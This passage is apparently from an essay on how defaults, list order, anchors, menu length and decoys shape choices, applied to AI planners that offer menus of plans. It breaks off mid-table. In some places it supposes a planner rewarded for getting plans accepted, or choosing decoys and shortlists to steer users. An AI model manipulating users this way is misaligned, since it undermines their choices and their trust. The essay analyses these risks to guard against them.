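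The fixed effort of leaving a default can't easily explain this, because people with more to gain should be the first to make that effort. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues therefore add a term, k, for passing shocks to attention, such as a talk with a pharmacist or a free afternoon. In their model, a person chooses actively when β(v* − v_d) − c + k is at least zero, where v* − v_d is the gain from replacing the default with the best option, β is the weight the person gives that gain, and c is the fixed effort. In the extreme case where β is zero, the person acts only if k is at least as large as c, however bad the default is.

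If people keep a default because they aren't paying attention, making it deliberately bad harms them without prompting them to choose. Suppose a chance event prompts ten of 100 people like the woman in the example to choose in a given year, whatever plan they are in. Lowering the default's value from $300 to $270 then prompts no one else to choose and costs the other 90 people $30 each. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues conclude that Medicare would do better to match people to plans that cover their drugs, as Maine already does.

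Large differences in how much effort people need to decide could also weaken the link between how well a plan suits its members and how often they leave it. To see whether the same people always pay attention, Brot-Goldberg and colleagues looked at plans that closed, after which Medicare assigned every member a new default. Of members who had made an active choice before, 25.6 percent made one again, compared with 7.7 percent of the rest. So some people are more attentive than others, but about three-quarters of the earlier active choosers kept the new default. In their model, about two-thirds of the variation in attention comes from temporary shocks. The published version of the study (2023) also attributes differences in active choice to such shocks rather than to some members being inherently attentive.

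The people in the Medicare study are poor, mostly elderly and dealing with a complicated insurance system, so they are probably more passive than most. In the Afghan trial, by comparison, 48 percent of employees changed their contribution rate within six months. Still, both studies show that a default can have a large effect even when people know that nobody chose it for their benefit. Medicare describes its assignment as random, and Roshan, the employer in the Afghan trial, held a lottery, so implied endorsement can't explain much of either result.

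### The default as advice

Elsewhere, people often have good reason to think that someone chose the default deliberately. The default then works as an implied endorsement only if the people who set defaults tend to preselect what they favour and the people who face them infer this. In four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (*Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, 2006) found that a policymaker's choice of default can reveal their attitude, and that default effects arise partly because people read the default as a recommendation.

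Researchers can use company records to separate a default's effect as advice from its effect on effort by studying people the default does not cover. When the firm that Madrian and Shea studied began enrolling new staff automatically, existing employees still had to sign up, so the new rule made no option easier for them. Their participation and investment decisions changed anyway, which Madrian and Shea took as a sign that these employees read the default as the company's advice.

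If people treat a default as advice, its effect should depend on who they think is giving it. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers in which defaults were less effective when participants distrusted whoever had set them. Such distrust could lead some people to reject an option because it is preselected. Effort and inattention can't explain these rejections, because both only keep people with the default. Professionals may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame.

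### The default as a starting point

A default can also change how people evaluate the options. Someone who thinks of the preselected option as already hers will judge the alternatives by what she would gain or lose by switching, and most people dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size. Psychologists call this kind of comparison reference dependence, and Jachimowicz and colleagues use the term endowment for the sense that one already has the default.

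Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, tested the idea with light bulbs. Participants imagined that a contractor had finished work on their home and fitted 18 bulbs, either incandescent ones costing $9 in total or more efficient fluorescent ones costing $54. He offered to swap them for the other kind with no charge for labour. Swapping out incandescent bulbs meant losing $45 now and gaining lower electricity bills, while swapping out fluorescent bulbs meant giving up the lower bills and gaining $45. In the first experiment, with 190 participants, 44 percent chose incandescent bulbs when these were already in place and 20 percent when the fluorescent ones were. A second experiment with 126 people gave almost the same result.

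Dinner and colleagues asked participants to write down their thoughts about the choice. People tended to list the advantages of the installed bulb earlier, and to list more of them. Dinner and colleagues explain this with a theory of memory in which people decide by asking themselves a series of questions, such as "why keep these?" and "why change?". Answering the first question makes answers to the next one harder to recall, so the default affects the choice by determining which question people ask first, and therefore which option they find more reasons for.

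The thoughts statistically accounted for much of the default's effect. Neither the time participants took to decide nor their sense that the contractor wanted a particular answer predicted whether they kept the default. But the statistical link doesn't show that the thoughts caused the choice, because someone who already prefers a bulb will think of its advantages first. Dinner and colleagues therefore controlled the order of the thoughts in a third experiment. The default effect was 39 points when participants had to begin with the case for the installed bulb, but 7 points, no longer distinguishable from chance, when they had to begin with the case for the other bulb.

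Dinner and colleagues say that reversing the order eliminated the default effect, but the effect could also have persisted while the order of thoughts offset most of it. In the first comparison, the default and the order of thoughts favoured the same bulb, and in the second they favoured different ones. If the remaining 7 points also favoured the default, a default effect of 23 points and a separate order effect of 16 would produce both figures, since 23 + 16 = 39 and 23 − 16 = 7. The first two experiments also found a default effect of 23 points. The third experiment had only about 30 people in each of its four groups, so all these numbers are rough. The experiment gives good reason to think that the order of someone's thoughts can offset a default, but weaker reason to think that defaults work by changing that order.

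Jachimowicz and colleagues compared these causes across the 58 studies, in which the average default effect was d = 0.68. Few of the original researchers had measured why their defaults worked, so two trained coders read each study's design and rated how much it probably involved endorsement, endowment and ease. Each extra point for endorsement, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with an increase of 0.32 in d. Studies whose default seemed to represent the status quo had effects about 0.31 larger than the others. Ratings for ease had no detectable association with the size of the effect.

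Effort may still matter. Jachimowicz and colleagues note that experimenters seldom vary how hard it is to switch, whereas governments do. Chile, for example, used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. The ratings are also noisy, and the endowment result weakened under a more cautious statistical method. The endorsement result held up better, and the difference of 0.64 between the top and bottom of its scale is nearly as large as the average default effect.

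### What each cause predicts for an AI planner

Developers can make switching between an AI's plans almost effortless by putting a button beside each one, but the evidence suggests that much of the default effect would remain. Participants in the 2003 organ-donor experiment could switch with one click, and the Afghan employees could switch with a text message, yet both studies found a default effect of about 40 percentage points. A button saves people from filling out a form, but they still have to compare the plans, and the preselected plan still looks like the one the AI endorses.

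Users have to think more about options that the planner describes in less detail. Suppose it drafts its recommended plan in full, with a schedule, a budget and a list of risks, but describes each alternative in two sentences. A user interested in an alternative must then work out the missing details or ask for them. If this extra work added $20 to the cost of switching in the earlier example, the total would be $50, and even someone without present bias would stay with a plan worth $40 less than the best one. The Afghan consultation suggests that drafting the alternatives just as fully would help some users choose them, since employees were more willing to switch after seeing what each contribution rate would give them.

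Someone who has just opened a menu of plans knows she has a choice, so the inattention seen among Medicare members should matter less. It matters more when a plan takes effect unless somebody objects, for instance when a planner sends proposals to a manager and goes ahead if the manager doesn't reply within 24 hours. If managers behave like Medicare members, whether they object will depend more on how busy they are that day than on how bad the plan is.

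People consult an AI planner for its knowledge, so a preselected plan is likely to carry a stronger implied endorsement than a default on a pension form, even if the developer didn't intend it as advice. The more expert people think the planner is, the better they will expect the preselected plan to be and the less they will expect to gain by looking further. A planner's defaults should therefore influence people more as its reputation grows.

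Keeping the plan that an AI planner has preselected is reasonable if the planner is competent and shares the user's goals. Suppose it picks the better of two plans nine times in ten, and the user alone does so seven times in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the planner will be right in about four out of five disagreements, so she should usually accept its choice. But the preselected plan would look the same if the developer had rewarded the planner for getting its plans accepted, or if the software simply preselected whichever plan it finished first. Dinner and colleagues recommend that policymakers whose defaults work because people read them as endorsements either endorse them openly or make clear that they are not recommendations. A developer could do the same for a preselected plan.

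The reason a user keeps a default also affects whether the choice is still her own. Decision Science News argues that people keep their autonomy if they understand that a default may be a recommendation or an attempt to manipulate them, but that a default intrudes on their autonomy if they keep it because they don't know they can choose or because switching is too burdensome. Regulating the default alone may not be enough to protect them. In a paper summarised by The Living Library, Lauren Willis examined a legal default on overdraft coverage for bank accounts and found that firms could systematically undermine it. Similarly, a developer who had to leave every plan unticked would still control how fully the planner described each one.

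Reference dependence could remain even if switching were free and users knew that the tick meant nothing. Suppose the preselected plan takes a year, and a rival would finish two months sooner but cost $50,000 more. Users will see the rival as an extra expense. If the rival were preselected, they would see the year-long plan as a two-month delay. A developer could test for this by giving every plan the same level of detail and telling one group of users that the software ticks a plan at random, as Roshan's employees knew about their lottery. If that group still favored the ticked plan, the main cause would have to be something other than advice or the work of filling in the alternatives, and reference dependence would be a leading candidate.

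## What being listed first is worth

Even if an AI planner preselects nothing, one plan has to come first on the list, and that position can make people more likely to choose it. People tend to read from the top and stop when they find something good enough, so they may never reach the later options. They may also assume the first plan is the one the AI recommends. A note explaining that the order is random would remove that assumption, but the first plan would still benefit from being read first.

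### Stopping at the first good result

In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell and Taylor (2008) altered the order of results on a major search engine and compared several explanations of how people's clicks changed. Two simple explanations, that some users click the first result whatever it is and that attention just fades down the page, fitted badly. The cascade model, in which a user reads the results in order, clicks the first worthwhile one and then leaves, best explained clicks near the top.

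Let a_r be the appeal of the item at rank r, meaning the chance that someone who reads it will choose it. A user reads it only after passing over everything above it, so the chance that she chooses it is

P(r) = a_r × (1 − a_1) × (1 − a_2) × … × (1 − a_(r−1)).

Suppose a menu has five equally good items, each with an appeal of 0.3. Of 100 users, 30 choose the first item and 70 read on. Of those 70, 21 choose the second item and 49 read on, and the pattern continues down the menu. The first item ends up with about four times as many users as the fifth, although nobody thinks it is better. Even if everyone who reached the fifth item chose it, it would get only 24 users.

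The size of the advantage depends on how easily the items satisfy people. These are the choices of 100 users at three levels of appeal:

| Item chosen | Appeal 0.1 | Appeal 0.3 | Appeal 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Second | 9 | 21 | 16 |
| Third | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| Fourth | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| Fifth | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| None | 59 | 17 | 0 |

Moving an item from last place to first gains it 3 points when its appeal is low, 23 when moderate and 80 when high. So if people really do stop at the first good option, order matters most when all the options are good, as they would be in a menu of the "presumably excellent" plans that Drexler describes. Users would lose little if the plans were nearly interchangeable, but more if all were acceptable and one was cheap and slow while another was fast and risky, because most users would never see the trade-off that suited them best.

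Craswell and Taylor found that the model worked best for the early ranks. It assumes that users never go back to an earlier item or weigh two items against each other, so the table shows how order can affect people who don't compare at all. Someone choosing a plan for a company will probably compare more than someone looking for a web page.

### Hotels in random order

Websites usually put their best products near the top, so the popularity of those products doesn't show that their position made them popular. Between November 2012 and June 2013, the travel site Expedia avoided this problem by showing about a third of its users hotels in random order. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, used the results to separate the effect of rank on what people look at from its effect on what they buy.

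Users were much more likely to click on hotels near the top of the list. On the randomly ordered lists, which usually had about 30 hotels, they clicked on hotels in the first five slots 6.2 percentage points more often than on those in slot 21 or below. The advantage was 2.7 points for slots 6 to 10 and less than one point for slots 16 to 20. The average hotel got a click only about 4 percent of the time, so these differences are large.

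Once users had opened a hotel's page, its position on the list made no detectable difference to whether they booked it. About 7 percent of clicks led to a booking, and the difference between the first five slots and those from 21 on was 0.01 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.6. Hotels at the top still got more bookings, but only because more people clicked on them. The comparison is imperfect because people who click on the 25th hotel may be more patient or harder to please than people who click on the second. Expedia also released only searches with at least one click, so the data exclude people who left without clicking.

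Without the random order, Ursu would have overestimated the effect. On Expedia's normal lists, hotels near the top got more clicks and more bookings per click because the site had put the more suitable hotels there. The 2018 journal version of *The Power of Rankings* estimates that each place further down the list deters users about as much as a price increase of $1.92. One earlier estimate, made without random ordering, was $35.

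Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, analysed the same searches and found that moving a hotel from the middle of the list to the top raised its chance of a click by 1.8 points and its chance of a booking by 0.1 points. The average hotel on these lists had only a 0.27 percent chance of a booking, so 0.1 points is an increase of 38 percent, though it is far smaller than the 27 to 30 points for an average default. When there are many options, a presentation effect tends to be small in points even if it greatly changes each option's chance of being chosen.

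Cheap hotels gained most from a high position. Moving up one place added 0.19 percentage points to the click rate of a hotel at the 10th percentile of price, but less than 0.07 points at the 90th. Hotels that were more appealing overall also gained more. The cascade model predicts this, because more people see an item when it is placed higher, and a larger share of them click on it if it is appealing.

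A good ranking can therefore help people who stop early. Greminger simulated hotel lists designed to maximise the site's revenue, the number of bookings or the benefit to customers, and all three left customers better off than random order did. Even the revenue-maximising list put appealing hotels near the top, because few people book a hotel they don't like. Two earlier analyses of the same data found more conflict between these aims, so the result depends on how the search is modelled. Greminger also counted only revenue that rises with the price of the booking. A site that sells its top positions to advertisers has other reasons for its ordering, and the same might be true of an AI planner whose developer rewarded it for getting plans accepted.

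### Effort and trust

Users may have clicked less on the lower hotels because reaching them took effort, or because they assumed Expedia had put the worse hotels further down. Ursu tested the first explanation using ads that offered an unnamed hotel at a discount. When an ad appeared in the fifth slot, it pushed the fifth hotel down to the sixth. Users could still see that this was the fifth hotel on the list, so their opinion of its quality should not have changed, but they had to look slightly further to find it.

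Clicks on that hotel fell by 1.8 points, or by 2.1 points after Ursu adjusted for the features of the hotel and the search. Ursu concludes that position matters because lower hotels take more effort to find. But over nine in ten searches included the advertisements, which left few for comparison, and the interval around the adjusted figure runs from about 0.1 to 4 points. The estimate also looks high for the effort of moving down one slot, since hotels lost an average of only about 0.7 points per slot between the first five slots and the next five. The advertisement may have distracted some users or taken some of their clicks, and the data do not record clicks on advertisements. However, Ursu found a similar fall among people who went on to click lower down, who were less likely to have left the list for the advertisement.

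This is some evidence that effort matters, but it doesn't rule out trust. Users may have trusted Expedia's order equally with and without the advertisement, in which case the comparison would cancel out the effect of that trust. Measuring that effect requires keeping the items in place and changing what people believe about the order, for example by telling half the users that the list is random. If users favor the top item only because they stop reading early, this should make no difference, but if they also trust the ranker, the top item should lose some of its advantage.

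Secretly reversing a list sorted by quality would also help separate the two explanations. People who stop at the first good result would skip the weak ones now at the top and read further down, while people who trust the ranker would be more likely to choose one of the weak ones. Trust probably matters more for an AI planner than for a hotel site, where users can judge each hotel from its price and photographs.

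### When order matters little

In elections, the effect of being listed first depends on what voters already know. Since 1975, California has used a random ordering of the alphabet to decide where candidates for statewide office appear on the ballot. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, studied the state's elections from 1978 to 2002 and found that order had very little effect on major-party candidates' vote shares in general elections. Most voters presumably had a preferred party and could find its candidate anywhere on the ballot.

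Voters in California's local elections have less to go on because the ballots carry no party labels. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) examined more than 29,000 of these contests between 1995 and 2021, also with random ballot order, and found that candidates listed first received more votes. *A Bayesian take on ballot order effects* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, calls it plausible that order matters more in minor races. It also discusses a claim that ballot order decided the 2016 presidential election, which would have required a swing of 1.2 percent in Florida. The post concludes that the real effect was probably smaller, but that it may have been one of several that together decided a close race.

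Asking people to rank the options may also reduce the advantage of coming first. *Analyzing ballot order effects when voters rank candidates* covers mayoral and congressional elections from 2022 that let voters rank several candidates. Particular positions on the ballot seemed to influence these voters less, but the layout could still affect their rankings because some appeared to fill them out in a pattern. A planner that asked users to rank its plans might have the same problem if some people numbered them from top to bottom.

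A short menu reduces the advantage of being listed first if people read all of it. In the example with five equally good items, an item gains 23 points by moving from last place to first. If half the users read the whole menu and ignore the order, the gain falls to about 11. But someone who reads five vague descriptions may still pick the first because they can't tell the options apart. In a 2026 shopping experiment, placing items first in a chat had little effect on choices, so position may matter much less in a conversation than on a page of 30 hotels.

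Order should therefore have the least influence on a user who knows what she wants and is choosing among a few plans with clearly labelled differences. It should have more influence if she has no settled view and the plans are long, because she is then more like a voter in a local election.

### When an AI makes the ranking

A developer can defend a strong first-position effect on the grounds that the AI put the best plan first, but only if the AI's ranking reflects the quality of the plans. Language models must also receive the plans in some order, and that order can affect how they rank them.

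Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to rank films for users, given information about their tastes. They gave it each list once in a random order and once with that order reversed. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.67 for lists of ten films, so about one pair in six switched places. For lists of 30 it fell to 0.47, or about one pair in four.

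Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so some of this disagreement could be chance. Bito and colleagues left one set of ten-film lists unshuffled between runs, and repeated rankings of those lists had a tau of 0.90. When they reversed the same lists, tau fell to 0.63, so order appears to explain most of the disagreement.

The model was more consistent when Bito and colleagues asked it to pick one film, removed that film from the list and repeated this until none were left. Tau rose to 0.75 for ten films and 0.69 for 30. This method takes one request per item, and on a second set of lists, which contained books, the rankings matched users' known favourites slightly less well.

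Newer models seem to depend less on order, though not all do. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) tested twelve models, including recent ones from Anthropic. Each model recommended one of five invented hotels in each of more than 3,000 trials, with price, guest rating, position and other features assigned at random. On average, the models recommended a hotel 2.1 percentage points less often in the second slot than in the first, and 3.7 points less often in the fifth. Being first was worth as much as a price cut of about $12 a night.

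That average describes hardly any of the models well. Most were nearly neutral about position, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. That gap implies that it recommended the first hotel in roughly 41 percent of trials and each of the others in about 15 percent. If all twelve models are weighted equally, Gemini accounts for around three-quarters of the average advantage, and the other eleven favoured the first hotel by less than a point on average.

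A user could not have discovered this from the models' explanations. Baig and colleagues asked each model to explain its choice, and position came up in at most 0.7 percent of the answers. These results come from a single preprint. In a separate check, almost all the models that the researchers did not run themselves gave the same answer every time they were given the same list. Getting the same answer repeatedly therefore doesn't rule out an order effect, because a model can consistently favour whichever option is listed first.

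The problem could grow when one AI's ranking becomes another's input. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had AI agents choose in turn among 48 unfamiliar songs and decide which to recommend. Some agents saw how many recommendations each song already had, with the songs in random order, while others saw the most recommended songs first. In 12 of the 13 models tested, sorting the list moved choices further from those of independent agents, who saw no counts. It also made the outcome depend heavily on which agents happened to go first. In all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices on the sorted lists predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did.

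Hashemi and colleagues also told the agents that the list was ordered by recommendations, so the effect may include deference to other agents as well as a preference for the top of the list. People behave somewhat similarly. In the earlier experiment with human listeners that this one copied, listing songs by popularity made their success more unequal and harder to predict, although good songs tended to recover eventually.

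Suppose several planners submit equally good plans and another model ranks them in the order they arrived. Users who read from the top or trust the ranking would choose the first plan most often. They would be treating its rank as a judgment of quality, when it showed only which planner was fastest. A developer could detect this by giving the ranking model the same plans in different orders and checking whether the top plan changes.

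## Anchoring numbers, the length of the menu and the options placed beside the favourite

Shuffling the plans on a menu would prevent any one of them from benefiting from its position. It would not change the figures beside each plan, the number of plans or the other plans offered alongside it. Those features can also sway a choice, though the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

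### The number seen first

An anchor is a number that pulls a person's judgment toward it when seen beforehand. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in 1974, with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. As UXmatters' *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026) recounts, the median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65, even though they knew the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

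To compare the effects of anchors across studies, researchers can divide the gap between the two groups' estimates by the gap between the two anchors. The result is 0 if people ignore the anchor and 1 if they adopt it. For the wheel it is 20/55, or 0.36, so each extra point on the wheel raised the typical estimate by about a third of a point.

Anchoring of this kind replicates unusually well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) had 36 laboratories test more than 6,000 people on four such questions, including the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago. On all four, the estimates of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by more than one standard deviation. Better information doesn't necessarily reduce anchoring. In *The Robustness of Anchoring in a Naturalistic VR‐Based Task*, participants judged heights inside a virtual scene,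 and those with more information gave better estimates but were no less anchored.

The evidence on prices is less settled. In an experiment published in 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked business students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might really have to. Those with numbers in the upper half offered between 57 and 107 percent more than those in the lower half, depending on the product. In other experiments, people stated how much money they wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise.

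Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated part of this work in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* and found anchoring effects only around half as large, according to a summary, *Maniadis, Tufano, and List (2014) on Anchoring Effects* (2015). Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) objected in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones. A second estimate can be half the first without contradicting it if both are imprecise. An arbitrary number therefore probably does affect what people will pay, but the range of 57 to 107 percent is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

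### Estimates inside a plan

A plan usually states its expected cost, duration and chance of success. All three are guesses about facts the reader doesn't know, and anchoring is strongest for such guesses. A manager who would have expected a project to take nine months might say eight after reading "six months", if anchoring moves her estimate a third of the way toward that figure. She may then approve a schedule that she would have rejected if she had made her own estimate first.

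Unlike the wheel, the planner's estimate is evidence, so she should give it some weight. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, makes a similar objection to an experiment in which researchers told participants that an AI was 85 percent accurate, when its accuracy on the test cases was 66.5 percent. He is reluctant to call people biased for acting on information designed to deceive them. A shift toward an AI's figure shows that the figure influenced the person, but whether it had too much influence depends on how accurate it was and what the person could know about its accuracy.

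Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert*, measured how much slightly wrong figures influenced people's estimates. Shortly before the 2024 Olympics, they asked 273 people, many of them active in the sports concerned, to estimate teams' chances of winning football, handball and hockey matches. Some matches came with a probability attributed to an AI or a human expert. The researchers had actually taken a realistic probability from betting odds and shifted it up or down, so that the high and low versions were about 15 points apart. The participants' estimates ended up 4.75 points apart, again about a third of the gap. Participants followed the figures labelled as the AI's slightly more than those labelled as the expert's, but the difference could be due to chance.

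Afterwards, 51 percent of participants said that neither source had helped them, but their estimates had moved by 2.7 points. A developer therefore can't rely on asking users how much a planner's figures influence them.

A pull of a third would not be too much for good advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30 percent of the way toward an adviser's estimate, although moving halfway would generally have been rational for well-meant, independent advice. The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but people seem to have given a number from a random wheel about as much weight as they give an adviser's estimate. That would mean they give worthless numbers too much weight and good advice too little.

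Rosbach and colleagues also tested 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's estimate counted for nearly as much in the final answer as the expert's own earlier estimate, and for more when time was short. If an expert's own estimate were 20 percent and the AI's were 40, equal weights would give a final answer of 30, which is above the 25 percent that one kind of DNA test requires.

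In about 7 percent of the judgments made with the AI, the expert had been on the correct side of that threshold when working alone but moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. The AI also made the experts more accurate overall, so hiding its estimates would have done more harm than good.

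### Judging before the AI or after it

It might be safer for people to make their own judgment before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran the best recent trial of this with professionals, reported in *From Tool to Teammate*. They gave 70 American doctors written cases to diagnose and a specially configured version of GPT-4 to work with. They randomly assigned some doctors to consult the AI from the start and others to write down their own answers first. Specialists then marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

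Doctors who judged first scored 75 percent before seeing the AI's opinion and 82 percent afterwards. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent, but the difference between 82 and 85 could be chance (the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, however, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (interval about 1 to 16).

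This trial measured accuracy, and the AI working alone scored nearly 90 percent, so a doctor anchored by its answer would mostly have been anchored on something correct. An experiment has to include bad advice to measure the harm from anchoring.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* tests the effect of judging first with a task closer to choosing a plan. Trainee teachers read classroom scenarios and picked a teaching plan for each. One randomly assigned group chose a plan before seeing the AI's recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third never saw one. Everyone could then revise their choice. As the title reports, the trainees who judged first were less susceptible to misleading recommendations. Together with the doctors' results, this suggests that judging first helps people when the AI is wrong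 but may lead to worse choices when it is right.

In the doctors' trial, those who judged first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested to Everett and colleagues that it often didn't, and that its opinion leaned toward the doctor's. A user who wants an independent second opinion from a planner should therefore withhold her own estimate until the planner has given its figures.

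Words can have a similar effect to numbers. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products, each with customer reviews and an AI-written summary of reviews, some of which the researchers had altered to be positive or negative. The summaries shifted people's opinions more when they came before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants still rated the reviews as more helpful. If the same holds for plans, a planner's one-paragraph summary will influence how people read the full document beneath it. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) tested the opposite use of AI, a chatbot that encouraged people to reflect.

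### How many plans to show

An AI planner can write fifty plans as easily as five. The best-known evidence that more options can put people off comes from *When Choice Is Demotivating* (Iyengar and Lepper, 2000), which describes a tasting stand in a Californian supermarket that offered either 24 jams or 6. More passers-by stopped at the large display (145 of 242) than at the small one (104 of 260). But only 3 percent of those who stopped at the large display bought jam (4 of 145), compared with 30 percent at the small one (31 of 104).

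The 27-point difference is based only on people who chose to stop, and the bigger display may have drawn in more idle browsers. Counting everyone who walked past avoids that problem. Just under 2 percent of them bought jam when the stand had 24 varieties and 12 percent when it had 6, a gap of 10 points but still about a sevenfold difference.

Later experiments often failed to find anything similar. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 of them, with about 5,000 participants, in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* The average effect of a longer menu was d = 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. The individual results varied far more than chance would explain. Some long menus put people off and others attracted them, and these effects cancelled out in the average.

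Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice Overload*, found that long menus cause more trouble when the options are hard to compare, when the task is difficult (because of time pressure, for instance), when people don't know what they want, and when they have to choose rather than just browse. People then tend to put off the decision, or feel less confident in it and less satisfied with it. If one option is preselected, they can avoid the difficulty of choosing by accepting it.

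A menu of AI plans could easily meet all of these conditions. Drexler's menu is designed to present trade-offs, so no plan on it is an obvious winner, which makes the plans harder to compare. Someone who has to read twenty such plans by Friday, and has no settled view about cost and risk, is much more like the people who struggle with long menus than like a shopper who already knows they want strawberry jam.

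The obvious answer to a long menu is a shortlist. Suppose a user has a 30 percent chance of picking her best plan when she reads all twenty, and an 80 percent chance when she reads only three and it is among them. The shortlist then serves her better if it includes her best plan more than 37.5 percent of the time, since 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3. Three plans drawn at random would include it only 15 percent of the time, but a planner with even a fair idea of what she wants should easily exceed 37.5 percent.

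But she can't check that it did, and the other seventeen plans are no longer under consideration, though she rejected none of them. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) analyses this difficulty with a mathematical model in which an AI adviser has its own preferences and interprets the menu before making a recommendation. The adviser may overlook some options or even recommend one that isn't on the menu, like an assistant who is asked for an economics paper and returns one from political science.

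Kops and Tsakas show that the adviser's recommendations can match the user's preferences every time even though its own preferences differ. If it never recommends a certain plan, it may rank that plan last, or it may rank it first but have failed to consider it. In the second case, better information about the menu would correct the oversight and reveal a preference that nobody knew about. To identify the adviser's preferences fully, the user needs a stronger guarantee about how it interprets menus, which its recommendations alone may not provide.

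A shortlist with a link to the remaining plans keeps every option available, though the hotel searches suggest that few people would follow the link. Letting the user set the criteria, say by asking for the cheapest plan, the fastest and the least risky, does more to limit the influence of whoever shortens the list. She still depends on the planner's estimates, but she can see why each plan is there and can ask for a different three.

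### The plan beside the favourite

Whoever picks three plans out of twenty can also pick two that make the third look good. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, studied a simple way of doing this. It uses a decoy, an option that is worse than one of its rivals in every respect but not worse than the other. Plan C plays that part here:

| Plan | Duration | Cost |
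|---|---|---|
| A | 12 months | $4 million |
| B | 8 months | $6 million |
| C (decoy) | 14 months | $4.5 million |

Choosing between A and B is hard because it means deciding whether saving four months is worth $2 million. Comparing A with C is easy, because A is faster and cheaper. B is faster than C but costs more, so that comparison is less clear. Nobody has a reason to choose C, and by the usual theory of rational choice, adding it cannot make A more popular. Yet when Huber and colleagues added decoys like C to choices among cars, restaurants, beers and other goods, the share choosing the option the decoy was meant to favour rose by about 9 percentage points on average.

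If 50 people in 100 would choose A from a menu of two, an effect of that size would raise the number to 59. A decoy that favours B instead, such as a plan that takes 9 months and costs $7 million, would do the same for B and leave A with about 41. A planner that could choose the decoy could therefore move 18 choices in 100 between A and B, even if every figure on the screen were accurate.

Those numbers greatly overstate how well decoys work outside tables like this one. In a long series of experiments, *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) found the effect mostly where numbers described every feature of the options. When people saw a picture or tasted a drink instead of reading a quality score, the effect generally disappeared, and sometimes it reversed. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that year that decoys work only if people notice that one option beats the decoy and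 don't already have a strong preference. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it implies that decoys should do little in many ordinary purchases.

Plans are an awkward case because a planner can present the same plan in prose or in a table. Four pages of prose about a merger would hide the relation between A and C, while a summary table with columns for months and dollars makes it obvious. A conscientious designer would add such a table to help people compare plans, and it is probably still worth having. The designer can instead remove the decoy by deleting any plan that another plan on the menu beats or equals in every respect.

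Such a filter would not stop every manipulation of this kind. In the compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson described in 1989, an option becomes more popular when a more extreme one makes it the middle of the range. Adding a plan that takes 18 months and costs $3 million would put A in the middle, between a slow, cheap plan and a fast, expensive one. The filter would keep the new plan because it is cheaper than both others, and some users might want it. Nobody could tell from the menu alone whether the planner had included it for those users or to make A more popular.

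### One offer and a bad alternative

All the effects so far depend on some quirk or limit of human judgment, but control over the menu would confer power even without such flaws. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, showed this with a model of local budgets. An official, the agenda setter, proposes a level of spending, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level already fixed by law. The voters know exactly what they want, and so does the setter, who wants to spend as much as possible.

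A single chooser is enough to show how it works. Suppose her ideal budget is $50 million, and she judges any other budget by its distance from that, whether above or below. If the fallback is $20 million, refusing leaves her $30 million short. She will therefore accept anything up to $80 million, which is $30 million too much and so no worse than refusing. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. If she would say no, the setter asks for a dollar less.) In general, when the fallback is below her ideal, the most she will accept is

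2 × ideal − fallback.

| Fallback | Budget the setter proposes | Overspend |
|---|---|---|
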